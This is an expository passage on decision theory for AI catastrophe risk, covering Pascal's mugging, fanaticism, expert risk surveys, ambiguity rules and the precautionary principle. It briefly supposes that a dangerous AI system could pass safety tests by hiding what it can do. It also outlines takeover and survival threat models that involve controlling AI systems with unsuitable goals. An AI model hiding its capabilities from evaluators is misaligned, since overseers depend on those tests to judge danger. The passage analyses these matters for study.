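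Whether a probability falls below the cut-off depends on how people group the outcomes. Suppose the 20% risk from building now in the three-state example is spread evenly over the following ten years. The chance of catastrophe in any particular hour is then about one in 440,000. Someone who treats catastrophe in each hour as a separate outcome and uses Condorcet's cut-off would ignore every one of these outcomes, and so ignore a 20% chance that everyone dies.

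Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing the risk of a catastrophe by the hour in which it might happen no longer causes the risk to be ignored, because the hours are next to each other in the ranking and their probabilities add up. But the exact cut-off still matters far too much. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the cut-off is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it. People who use this method can also pay for something they could have kept for free.

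Supporters of cut-offs have tried to justify them as more than a convenience. Nicholas Smith argues that people with limited time can't distinguish a probability of zero from one that is nearly zero, so any workable rule must tolerate small errors. Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) replies that if we may ignore anything below some small number, the same tolerance should let us ignore anything below twice that number, then three times, and eventually everything. He adds that when there are finitely many outcomes, the version Smith seems to favor sets the cut-off below the probability of the least likely one, so it would not let Pascal ignore any of them.

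Monton argues that people live only once and don't get enough chances for long shots to pay off. Wilkinson thinks this may be a good reason for caution about one's own life, but a weaker one in morality, where very many people make separate choices. If they all take long shots, some will succeed. That reply works for independent charitable projects but not for a technology that could kill everyone, because after one failure nobody would be left to try again.

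### Doing without a formula

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) recommends a fourth response to the devil, which is to stop using formal decision theory. He compares decision theory to physics, where quantum mechanics and general relativity both work extremely well although nobody has reconciled them. People made reasonable decisions for most of history without a formula, and he thinks they can ignore the theory's results when probabilities become too small. He refuses to name an exact threshold because he doesn't believe there is one.

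The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments that this doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone disposed to accept some of the devil's trades and reject others will be reckless, timid or intransitive, whether or not they use a formula. Schwitzgebel answered that he doesn't have to decide in advance what he would do. If he were offered such a deal, he would no longer know what to believe about the world, or whether someone who lived that long would still be him.

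This attitude is sensible in the hypothetical case of the devil, but it is less useful to a foundation choosing between a project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster and another with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a much larger one. The foundation has to spend its money on something, and it can't use Schwitzgebel's view to decide whether either chance is too small to count.

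### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts that fanaticism sounds terrible. His main example is a donor who could spend $2,000 on bednets that would certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that may fill the universe in the distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might make infinitely many happy lives possible. By expected value, the research is better even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

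He doesn't trust the intuition that this must be wrong, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to doubt our intuitions about a 1% risk, but they don't show that people are wrong to keep their money when the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

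The more serious arguments for fanaticism are that rejecting it can let irrelevant facts affect a decision. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people are timid about creating happy lives, their choices can depend on what may be happening in a distant galaxy they can't affect. They might fail to prefer a much larger chance of creating far more lives here simply because of how many people might already exist there.

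Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principle behind this argument can't be right. The principle is that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Suppose lottery W creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives with the St Petersburg probabilities. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller, so W is clearly better than either. If the principle were true, running W both here and in the distant galaxy would be better than running X here and Y there. But Russell uses one extra coin toss to link X and Y, so that one always creates a single life and the other creates enough to make the total exactly twice what W creates. The supposedly better pair then always creates the same number of lives as the supposedly worse pair.

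Wilkinson makes a similar argument about the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and doesn't rank a particular long shot above a safe option. If they are uncertain enough about how good life was in the Indus Valley, the long shot can give the world as a whole at least as high a chance as the safe option of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. They should then prefer the long shot. But they also know that if archaeologists settled the question, they would stop preferring it, whatever the answer was. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

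Fanatics have the same problem. Russell imagines two independent gambles of the St Petersburg kind, one slightly better than the other. Whatever the better one pays, a fanatic who knows the result would rather have a turn at the other. So the fanatic prefers the better gamble now but would stop preferring it after learning its result, whatever that was. Weaker versions of both principles do support fanaticism, including one that covers only gambles with a finite number of outcomes, but it is hard to explain why the principles should hold only in those cases. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

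*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues that rejecting fanaticism in every case requires giving up one of three very plausible ideas: that preferences shouldn't be circular, that any outcome could be better or worse, and a minimal principle about preferring options that turn out better. It is still reasonable to refuse the mugger, since every consistent theory has some strange consequences, but an argument isn't wrong just because it multiplies a small probability by a large payoff.

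### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

The journalist Dylan Matthews made this accusation after attending a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, people there told him that reducing the danger from AI was enormously important even if the chance of success was arbitrarily small. He was right to call that argument a Pascal's mugging. He also doubted that anyone could tell whether a donation had a 10⁻¹⁵ or a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of helping.

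The accusation fails when a whole society is deciding and the risk is several per cent or more. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, has put the risk from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten. In the three-state example, waiting ten years lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. Nobody would call it a mugging if a doctor recommended a treatment that reduced a patient's risk of death by that much. The smallest probability in the table is 5%, so none of the cut-offs above would change the table, and building now still comes out ahead.

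Whether a project is a long shot depends on how much it changes the risk. A project that lowers a 20% risk by one part in a quadrillion is a long shot even though the risk itself is large. The reply to Matthews suggests that people who are uncertain should put their guesses closer to 50%. That would greatly overstate most projects' chances of success, since being unsure whether a $1,000 donation will prevent a catastrophe doesn't make the chance close to 50%. The reply's comparison with politics is more convincing. A volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between a one-in-100,000 and a one-in-10-million chance of changing the result, and people don't usually reject volunteering for that reason.

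The accusation is stronger when someone multiplies a tiny change in risk by an astronomical number of future people. Russell quotes Bostrom's estimate that a region of space around our galaxy could hold 10²³ people. If a donation has a one-in-10¹⁷ chance of preventing extinction, it saves, in expectation, less than a ten-millionth of a life among people alive today. Counting 10²³ future people raises the figure to a million lives. Almost all of the donor's reason to give then depends on a probability that nobody could estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

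Some of these calculations also make the change in risk look smaller than it is. In 2013, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in total, and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that the risk being reduced must be the total over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million, while many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15–20%. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, making extinction this century less likely by a millionth of a percentage point would add only about 50 expected lives. The larger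 figure could be roughly right on the large assumption that the risk soon falls to almost nothing and stays there.

Taken to its conclusion, this kind of reasoning affects everything people do. In Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger persuades Pascal's descendant that buying him a £2 pint has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion future lives, because the brewery also makes vaccines. He then explains that every other choice also carries a tiny chance of enormous consequences. Driving to one shop instead of another could cause a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal's descendant can invent a similarly silly danger for the other shop, but has no reason to think the two risks are exactly equal.

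### Muggings in favor of speed

The same objection applies to people who want to build quickly because the benefits could be enormous. In the now-or-never choice, a payoff of 35 justified a risk of up to about 97%, and a payoff of a billion would justify a 99.9999999% chance of killing everyone. Wilkinson's positronium research is also a technology project with a vast possible benefit.

An enormous payoff can also reverse the advice about pace. On the impersonal view, waiting beat building now by 33.25 to 28. Suppose somebody suggests a one-in-a-trillion chance that building now, and only building now, would lead to a future worth 10 trillion. This raises the score for building now to 38, so it wins. A cautious person could answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance that building now leads to suffering worth minus 10 trillion, and waiting would win again. If value has no limits, the answer depends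 on who thought of the last far-fetched possibility. A cut-off would remove both additions and leave the original comparison unchanged.

### One person's long shot

A project can be worthwhile for society even if each person who works on it is very unlikely to affect the outcome. Suppose that 10,000 researchers would together reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 19%, and that each contributes equally. For a government deciding whether to fund them, the project has a one-in-100 chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people, which is 80 million lives in expectation. For one researcher deciding whether to join, the chance of making the difference is one in a million. Joining would still save 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting anyone in the future, but the chance is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs. If every researcher ignored chances that small, nobody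 would do the work and the risk would stay at 20%.

Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't undermine the case for protecting the long-term future. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* illustrates one of the reasons with an asteroid heading for Earth. Many defence systems could fire at it, each with a tiny chance of hitting, and together they would probably succeed. If each operator ignores that tiny chance, the asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth. A sensible cut-off for ignoring probabilities therefore has to account for what other people are doing, and such a cut-off doesn't give individuals a general excuse to ignore dangers they could reduce together.

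Ordinary safety measures depend on the same reasoning. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, found it difficult to dismiss mainstream work on the long-term future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He still thought it naive to prioritize preventing extinction if the chance of success was only one in a quadrillion. Considering everyone's efforts together doesn't strengthen the case for a project like the positronium research, because even their combined efforts would almost certainly achieve nothing.

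## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

The arguments about muggers and long shots assume that people know roughly how small a probability is. Well-informed people disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI is nearer one in a thousand or one in two, and many critics think nobody has an estimate worth using.

### How far apart the estimates are

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, writes that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He says he isn't claiming precision. He means that several basic disputes about AI are still open and probably won't be resolved in time. A month earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the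 next decade". Maxwell (2026) reported Hubinger's post in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, a headline that gives the figure as 10% instead of more than 10%.

Surveys mostly give lower figures, but they ask about different things. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the views of an expert panel in May and June 2026. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study that collected three rounds of anonymous answers from 272 experts. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade each other. The tournament figures below are as quoted in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are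 too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

| Survey | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or something similar | 5% (10% on one version of the question) |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, at some point before 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
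| University of Queensland, 2026 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy, within five years and if nobody acts | Over 10% for each of 18 types of risk |

Some of the spread comes from these definitions, since a million deaths would be far short of extinction. But people who answer the same question also disagree widely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

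The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way AI Impacts framed its question. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that researchers at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about criminals using AI next year.

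The estimates differ enough to change which option is better in the three-state example, where a quarter of the risk remains after a ten-year wait. If that proportion stays fixed, waiting has the higher expected value whenever the risk of building now is above about 28%. At Irving's 50%, waiting has an expected value of 23.6 and building now 17.5, but at any of the survey figures for extinction, building now is better. The estimates matter less on the impersonal view, because waiting is then better at any risk above zero, unless other dangers during the wait cancel the gain.

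### The case against using the numbers

A forecaster can defend a probability by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by appeal to personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

Induction requires a reference class, a set of similar past events. Car insurers have one, and although choosing a different group of drivers might change their estimate by 20%, that is accurate enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of those involved building something more intelligent than its makers. Irving, who wants a pause, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restricting AI development, that this evidence is missing. In a June 2026 interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said that all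 the data so far come from models below superintelligence and that he expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level. He recalled that his team at DeepMind had trained a chatbot to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, but when they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

Scientists can deduce the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help scientists work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting the design of an AI system to the chance of losing control of it.

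That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster might support with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little a track record can prove about rare events. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The first is better, but they differ only on very unlikely events, and even there the difference in their scores is tiny. If ε is the second forecaster's minimum, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is roughly

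N ≈ 1/ε⁴

under the logarithmic scoring rule, and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, another common measure of accuracy. With a minimum of 1%, that comes to a hundred million forecasts or a trillion.

By the formula, larger probabilities take fewer forecasts to test. On the logarithmic rule, about 10,000 forecasts would expose someone who never went below 10%. But those forecasts would have to be about events similar to extinction by AI, and there are no such events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast of several AI research benchmarks was mostly right. Three-quarters of the same forecasters gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes from human-level AI. Their success with benchmarks is a good reason to trust their next benchmark forecast, but it adds little support to their forecasts of extremely bad outcomes.

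Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research. The logarithmic rule gives forecasters an infinite penalty if an event they called impossible happens, but almost no penalty for exaggerating a small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be a good political principle, but it doesn't make a low estimate more reliable than a high one.

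### Acting without an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A reader commented on their essay that the risk could also be high, so policies should do good in that case too. In the example, no option passes both tests, because waiting loses 8 if the technology is safe and building now loses everything if it isn't.

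A government that doesn't estimate the probabilities still acts as if it had. Building now has a higher expected value than waiting only if state B, where delay prevents a catastrophe, is less than about 30% as likely as state C, where delay is unnecessary. A government that lets companies build without estimating these odds therefore makes the same choice as one that has studied them and is confident that B is below that threshold.

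However, the argument shows only that some probabilities would justify the choice, not that the government believes them. The government might have used a rule that doesn't involve a single set of probabilities, and it might make a series of choices that no single set could explain.

Policy also depends less on the total risk than on how much an action would change it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) is too uncertain to defend any position on extinction by AI. He still thinks it would be worthwhile for mathematicians to reduce the probability by 0.1 percentage points, since this would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The expected number of lives saved is the same whether the total risk is 2% or 50%.

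The headline estimates don't contain this information. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers compared AI with an asteroid, for which scientists can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies already work on controlling their systems so that they can sell them.

### The Ellsberg choices

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices in which sensible people do not seem to act on definite probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random.

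Most people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. Most would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The first preference implies that

P(red) > P(black)

and the second that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

which means that black is more likely than red. Nobody can believe both. People seem to be choosing the bets whose odds they know, which economists call ambiguity aversion. It violates Savage's axioms, because the yellow balls affect the two bets in each pair equally and should drop out of the comparison.

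Howard Raiffa replied to this as well, pointing out that anyone who dislikes the bet on black can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. This gives a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the mixture, the same as betting on red. The reply works well for urns, where people can choose which color to bet on. But tossing a coin to decide which way to bet on superintelligence would not leave anyone equally well off whether it turned out to be safe or dangerous.

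### Maximin, regret and the least favorable odds

The simplest rule for unknown odds is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, either building now or waiting could kill everyone, while never building always scores 1, so never building is best under this rule.

Under minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, the chooser calculates each option's regret in each state, meaning how far it falls short of the best option for that state. In state B, waiting is best, so building now has a regret of 27. In state C, building now is best, so waiting has a regret of 8 and never building has a regret of 34. The chooser then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is waiting.

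Neither rule uses any probabilities, although people usually know something about them. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule that uses what they know, called maxmin expected utility. The chooser keeps every set of probabilities they can't rule out, calculates each option's expected utility under the least favorable one, and takes the option with the highest result. If C is the collection of probabilities they can't rule out, an option's score is

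V = min over p in C of (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ)

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done for expected utility. They weakened independence so that it applies only when the third option mixed into both has the same value in every state. They also required that mixing two equally good options never produces something worse, which reflects the appeal of Raiffa's coin. The rule explains Ellsberg's choices because a bet on black might have no chance of winning, while a bet on black or yellow always has a two-thirds chance.

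In the example, suppose the risk of building now could be anywhere from 5% to 75%. In the worst case, building now scores 0.25 × 35 = 8.75. If waiting always cuts the risk to a quarter of its current level, the worst case for waiting is a risk of 18.75% and a score of 21.9. But the chooser may be unable to rule out that ten years of safety research would achieve nothing. The worst-case risk of waiting is then also 75%, and waiting scores 0.25 × 27 = 6.75.

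| Rule | Build now | Wait ten years | Never build | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst payoff) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Never build |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 27 | 8 | 34 | Wait |
| Maxmin expected utility, if waiting cuts the risk to a quarter | 8.75 | 21.9 | 1 | Wait |
| Maxmin expected utility, if waiting might not help | 8.75 | 6.75 | 1 | Build now |

A rule designed for cautious people can favor building immediately. Someone who assumes the worst about the technology will want to wait, unless they also assume the worst about safety research, in which case they will expect people to die during a ten-year delay that achieves nothing.

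The result in the last row is fragile. If the chooser were sure that waiting would remove even a tenth of the risk, waiting would be slightly ahead again, at 8.78. Unlike the last row, minimax regret favors waiting for the same range of possibilities. If waiting could do anything from leaving the risk unchanged to cutting it to a quarter, building now could fall short of the best expected value by as much as 13.2, and waiting by at most 7.6.

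### How wide and how pessimistic

The range of possible odds is given in Ellsberg's urn, but with AI somebody has to choose it, and the upper end matters most. If waiting cuts the risk by three quarters, maxmin expected utility favors waiting when the highest risk in the range is above about 28%. The threshold is the same as for expected value, because maxmin here amounts to maximising expected value using the most worrying estimate. A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% or more. If the range stops at 12%, building now is best, and if it extends to Irving's 50%, waiting is best. People who disagree about the right probability would therefore still have to settle which estimates are too extreme to include.

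If the range includes every probability from 0 to 1, maxmin expected utility leads to the same choice as maximin, which is never to build. Few people would follow maximin consistently. It would rule out building even if never building had a utility of only one thousandth and the technology were 99.9999% likely to be safe. It also can't decide between the options if giving up the technology could be fatal too, for instance because only superintelligence could deflect an approaching asteroid. Some philosophers defend maximin only in narrow conditions, for instance when the safe option is already good enough.

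The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise that scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. If the risk could be anywhere from 5% to 75% and waiting cuts it to a quarter of its level, waiting is better than building now when the worst case gets more than about a third of the weight. Averaging removes the extreme pessimism, but people have to agree on the weight as well as the range.

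People who assume the worst can also go wrong by considering their decisions one at a time. Under maxmin expected utility, a $100 bet on black and a $100 bet on yellow are each worth nothing, because there may be no balls of that color. Together, the two bets have a two-thirds chance of paying $100. A government that judged each of its safety projects separately by this rule could reject all of them, even if it knew that one of them was likely to work.

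Minimax regret avoids some of this pessimism, but adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose a more powerful version of the technology could also be built now. It would be worth 60 in state C, but in states A and B people would suffer terribly before they died, for a score of −10. In state C, the regret from waiting rises from 8 to 33, because people could have had 60. The largest regret from building the ordinary version now is still 27, and the largest from building the more powerful version is 37. Building the ordinary version now therefore replaces waiting as the option with the smallest maximum regret.

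### Tests that make people less sure

Someone who uses maxmin expected utility may also pay to avoid information, as the risk-avoidant player did in the Allais choices. Suppose she has bet on black or yellow, and someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow while she can still switch to red or yellow. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, she will switch, because there may be no black balls. Accepting the offer therefore means trading a bet she values at $67 for red or yellow, which she values at $33 because there may be no yellow balls. If she cares only about expected money, she would pay up to $33 not to be told.

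Something similar could happen with safety tests. Suppose everyone agrees that a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A free test passes 90% of safe systems, but nobody knows how often a dangerous system would pass, because it might hide what it can do. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous could be as high as 22%. If it fails, the chance could be as high as 71%. Either result raises the highest risk the developers can't rule out.

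The maxmin developers would rather not run the test. With the example's payoffs, building now without it still scores 28. If they run it and wait ten years after a failure, their worst case is that every dangerous system passes and the test only delays safe ones, which scores 27.4. There is some reason for their refusal, since a test that dangerous systems always pass is worse than none. But they would refuse even if the test would probably catch most dangerous systems. An expected-value maximiser could ignore a result she thought worthless. The maxmin developers could do the same by deciding in advance to build whatever the result, but then there would be no point in testing.

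### Looking for plans that hold up

Robust decision making, the RAND method of testing plans against a very large number of possible futures, starts with plans instead of probabilities. Analysts find the combinations of assumptions that make a plan fail and describe them simply enough for people to judge how much they matter. The analysts then try to improve the plan and test it again.

In the three-state example, analysts would find that waiting becomes better than building now once state B is about 30% as likely as state C, and that this threshold depends on how many people die during the wait. If 8% of the population die instead of 22%, the threshold falls to about 9%. Better mortality forecasts could therefore help with the decision as much as better forecasts of AI risk, and they are much easier to get. The analysts would also look for a plan that loses less in state C, such as a two-year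 pause to find out whether building is safe.

The method still requires judgment about what is likely. Analysts who choose the plan that succeeds in the largest share of futures treat every future as equally likely, and the result depends on which futures they model.

The scope of the decision can also prevent any plan from being robust. A hundred new AI systems that each add a 0.3% risk of catastrophe would together create a risk of about 26%. Each release may look worthwhile by itself even if the whole series doesn't. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh concludes that people can't settle the choice by looking for a policy that is right at every scope, because different scopes call for different policies.

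### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think the problem goes beyond the chance of a catastrophe, because every choice has far-future consequences that nobody can foresee. A driver who stops for a pedestrian slightly delays everyone behind her, which may change which children they conceive and eventually who governs the country. Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that this kind of cluelessness is mostly harmless. The driver has no more reason to expect a future tyrant if she stops than if she doesn't, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation.

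Greaves was more worried about cases in which people have real reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good in the long run and that it is bad. Those arguments don't cancel out just because nobody knows which side is stronger.

Andreas Mogensen combines this with a permissive rule for imprecise probabilities, on which an option is acceptable unless some other option has a higher expected value under every set of probabilities the chooser can't rule out. He argues that people who care about the very long run might then be unable to say that giving to a malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children. In the example, where the risk is between 5% and 75% and waiting cuts it to a quarter of its original level, the same rule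 excludes never building but allows both building now and waiting, so it can't be used to choose between them.

The pace of AI looks like a hard case of Greaves's second kind. A pause could give safety researchers time, or it could hand the lead to less careful developers. Gowers's mathematicians might reduce the risk by 0.1%, or they might make companies confident enough to launch sooner, an effect Binder feared from better safety techniques. If nobody can say which effect is larger, the eight million expected lives could be lost rather than saved.

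But cluelessness doesn't favor building over waiting, so it can't justify carrying on as before. It is also less of a problem for people who count only those already alive, because they can ignore the distant future. They still have to ask whether a pause would make a catastrophe in the next few decades less likely, but evidence could help answer that.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

All of these rules, including expected value, start from a list of what could happen, and that list can leave out something important. A speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking gave the example of *The Economist*'s preview of 2020, which didn't mention a pandemic even though a professional team prepared it a few months before Covid-19 spread.

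Lists of AI dangers may have similar gaps. Vredenburgh was responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggest estimating the risk by asking how humanity might survive. Technical limits might stop AI from becoming powerful enough, society might ban the dangerous kinds, AI might turn out to have suitable goals, or people might reliably detect and control systems that don't. Humanity dies only if all four fail. If each had an even chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be one in sixteen, or about 6%.

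Vredenburgh objects that one of these could succeed without making people safe. She uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, in which a powerful agent deliberately does something catastrophic, and accumulative risks, in which the widespread use of AI slowly weakens institutions until a shock brings them down. Accumulative risks would remain even if AI stopped improving. If they had a 10% chance of destroying humanity in the cases that the model counts as survival, the total risk in the illustration would rise from 6% to about 16%. She also thinks the list of bad outcomes should include a future in which people survive and keep their freedom but AI takes so many of the resources that their lives are barely worth living.

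Adding a "something else" row to the three-state table doesn't help much, because nobody knows what payoffs to put in it. With a 10% probability on that row, waiting would overtake building now if its payoff there were higher by more than about 21. If building now had the higher payoff there, its lead would grow. A worst-case rule also can't account for a worst outcome that nobody has thought of.

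People can still look for weaknesses in institutions without knowing what will cause them to fail. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis, in which banks hold less and less cash for years and nothing goes wrong until they reach a tipping point. Small accidents may not give warning of this kind of danger, because the system absorbs small shocks until it is close to collapse. She recommends monitoring how well institutions that depend on AI would cope with sudden shocks, as central banks do with stress tests, though she thinks researchers still have to work out how to measure this.

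## The precautionary principle

By the time scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent the damage. Cases like this are one of the main reasons people want a precautionary principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The term covers a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protecting against it.

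Most versions of the precautionary principle specify a level of evidence, a level of harm and a required response. The economist Alan Randall gives the general form: if the evidence that an activity threatens harm is stronger than E, and the threat is more serious than T, people should respond with a remedy more potent than R. The versions differ mainly in how they fill in E, T and R.

### Weak and strong versions

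Governments adopted a weak version of the principle at a UN conference in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It applies only to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and says that states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against them. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who had made the same point in climate negotiations a year earlier: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

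In the three-state example, the Rio version rules out the argument that we should build now because nobody has proved the technology dangerous. The expected-value case for building now doesn't depend on that argument, since building now came out ahead even when catastrophe was assigned a 20% probability without any proof. This weak version of the principle is therefore compatible with all three options.

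The standard example of a strong version is the Wingspread statement, which came from a 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and describes it in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm is neither serious nor irreversible. It calls for precautionary measures even if cause and effect are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The participants complained that under cost-benefit analysis, new products get the benefit of the doubt and victims have to prove what harmed them. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds an earlier strong version in the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, which says activities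 "should not proceed" until their possible ill effects are fully understood.

### The paralysis objection

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle leads "in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk to health or the environment, so applying the principle consistently would rule out inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

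In the three-state example, either building now or waiting could kill everyone. During the wait, 22% of people die, many of them from diseases that the technology might have cured. Never building avoids the catastrophe, but nobody alive today gets the cures. All three options threaten human health, and nobody can prove that any of them is harmless.

A defender could reply that the Wingspread statement is about activities, and that not building something isn't an activity. That would make never building the only permissible option. Many people do think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. But the participants wanted to protect human health, and a sick person's health is at stake whether or not the technology is built. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, Sunstein suspects that people overlook this because they hate losses more than they enjoy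 gains, so they notice the dangers of a new technology more than the benefits they would miss without it.

Limiting the principle to extinction helps, but only if the principle also requires some evidence. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a rule that removes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some fixed level. If that level is set just above extinction, the only option left in the table is never building. But as the asteroid objection to maximin showed, giving up the technology could also lead to extinction, and Peterson's rule would then remove every option. A usable version therefore has to ignore some possibilities, however terrible.

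### Gardiner's core principle

Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, defends a narrower principle. He would judge options by their worst outcomes, as maximin does, but only under three conditions that he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The people choosing have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
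- The options they would reject have outcomes they can't accept.

In 2006 he added that the threats must be realistic. Sunstein quotes his example in *'We simply do not know'*. It is a choice between two gambles with unknown odds, where one pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone would choose the second. Sunstein objects that this makes the principle nearly trivial. Nobody needs a theory to give up a small gain to avoid a possible disaster, but disputes about policy arise because precautions are expensive.

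Gardiner thinks that climate change meets the conditions. The usual estimate when he wrote was that stabilising emissions would cost 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had worked out what a loss of that size would mean for Americans: they would reach in 2062 the income they would otherwise have reached in 2060. It is reasonable to say that people care little about a two-year delay in getting richer when the alternative may be catastrophic. (*There is no core to precaution*, published in 2009, disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions even in environmental cases, and suggests that the varied safety practices used in navigation match them better.)

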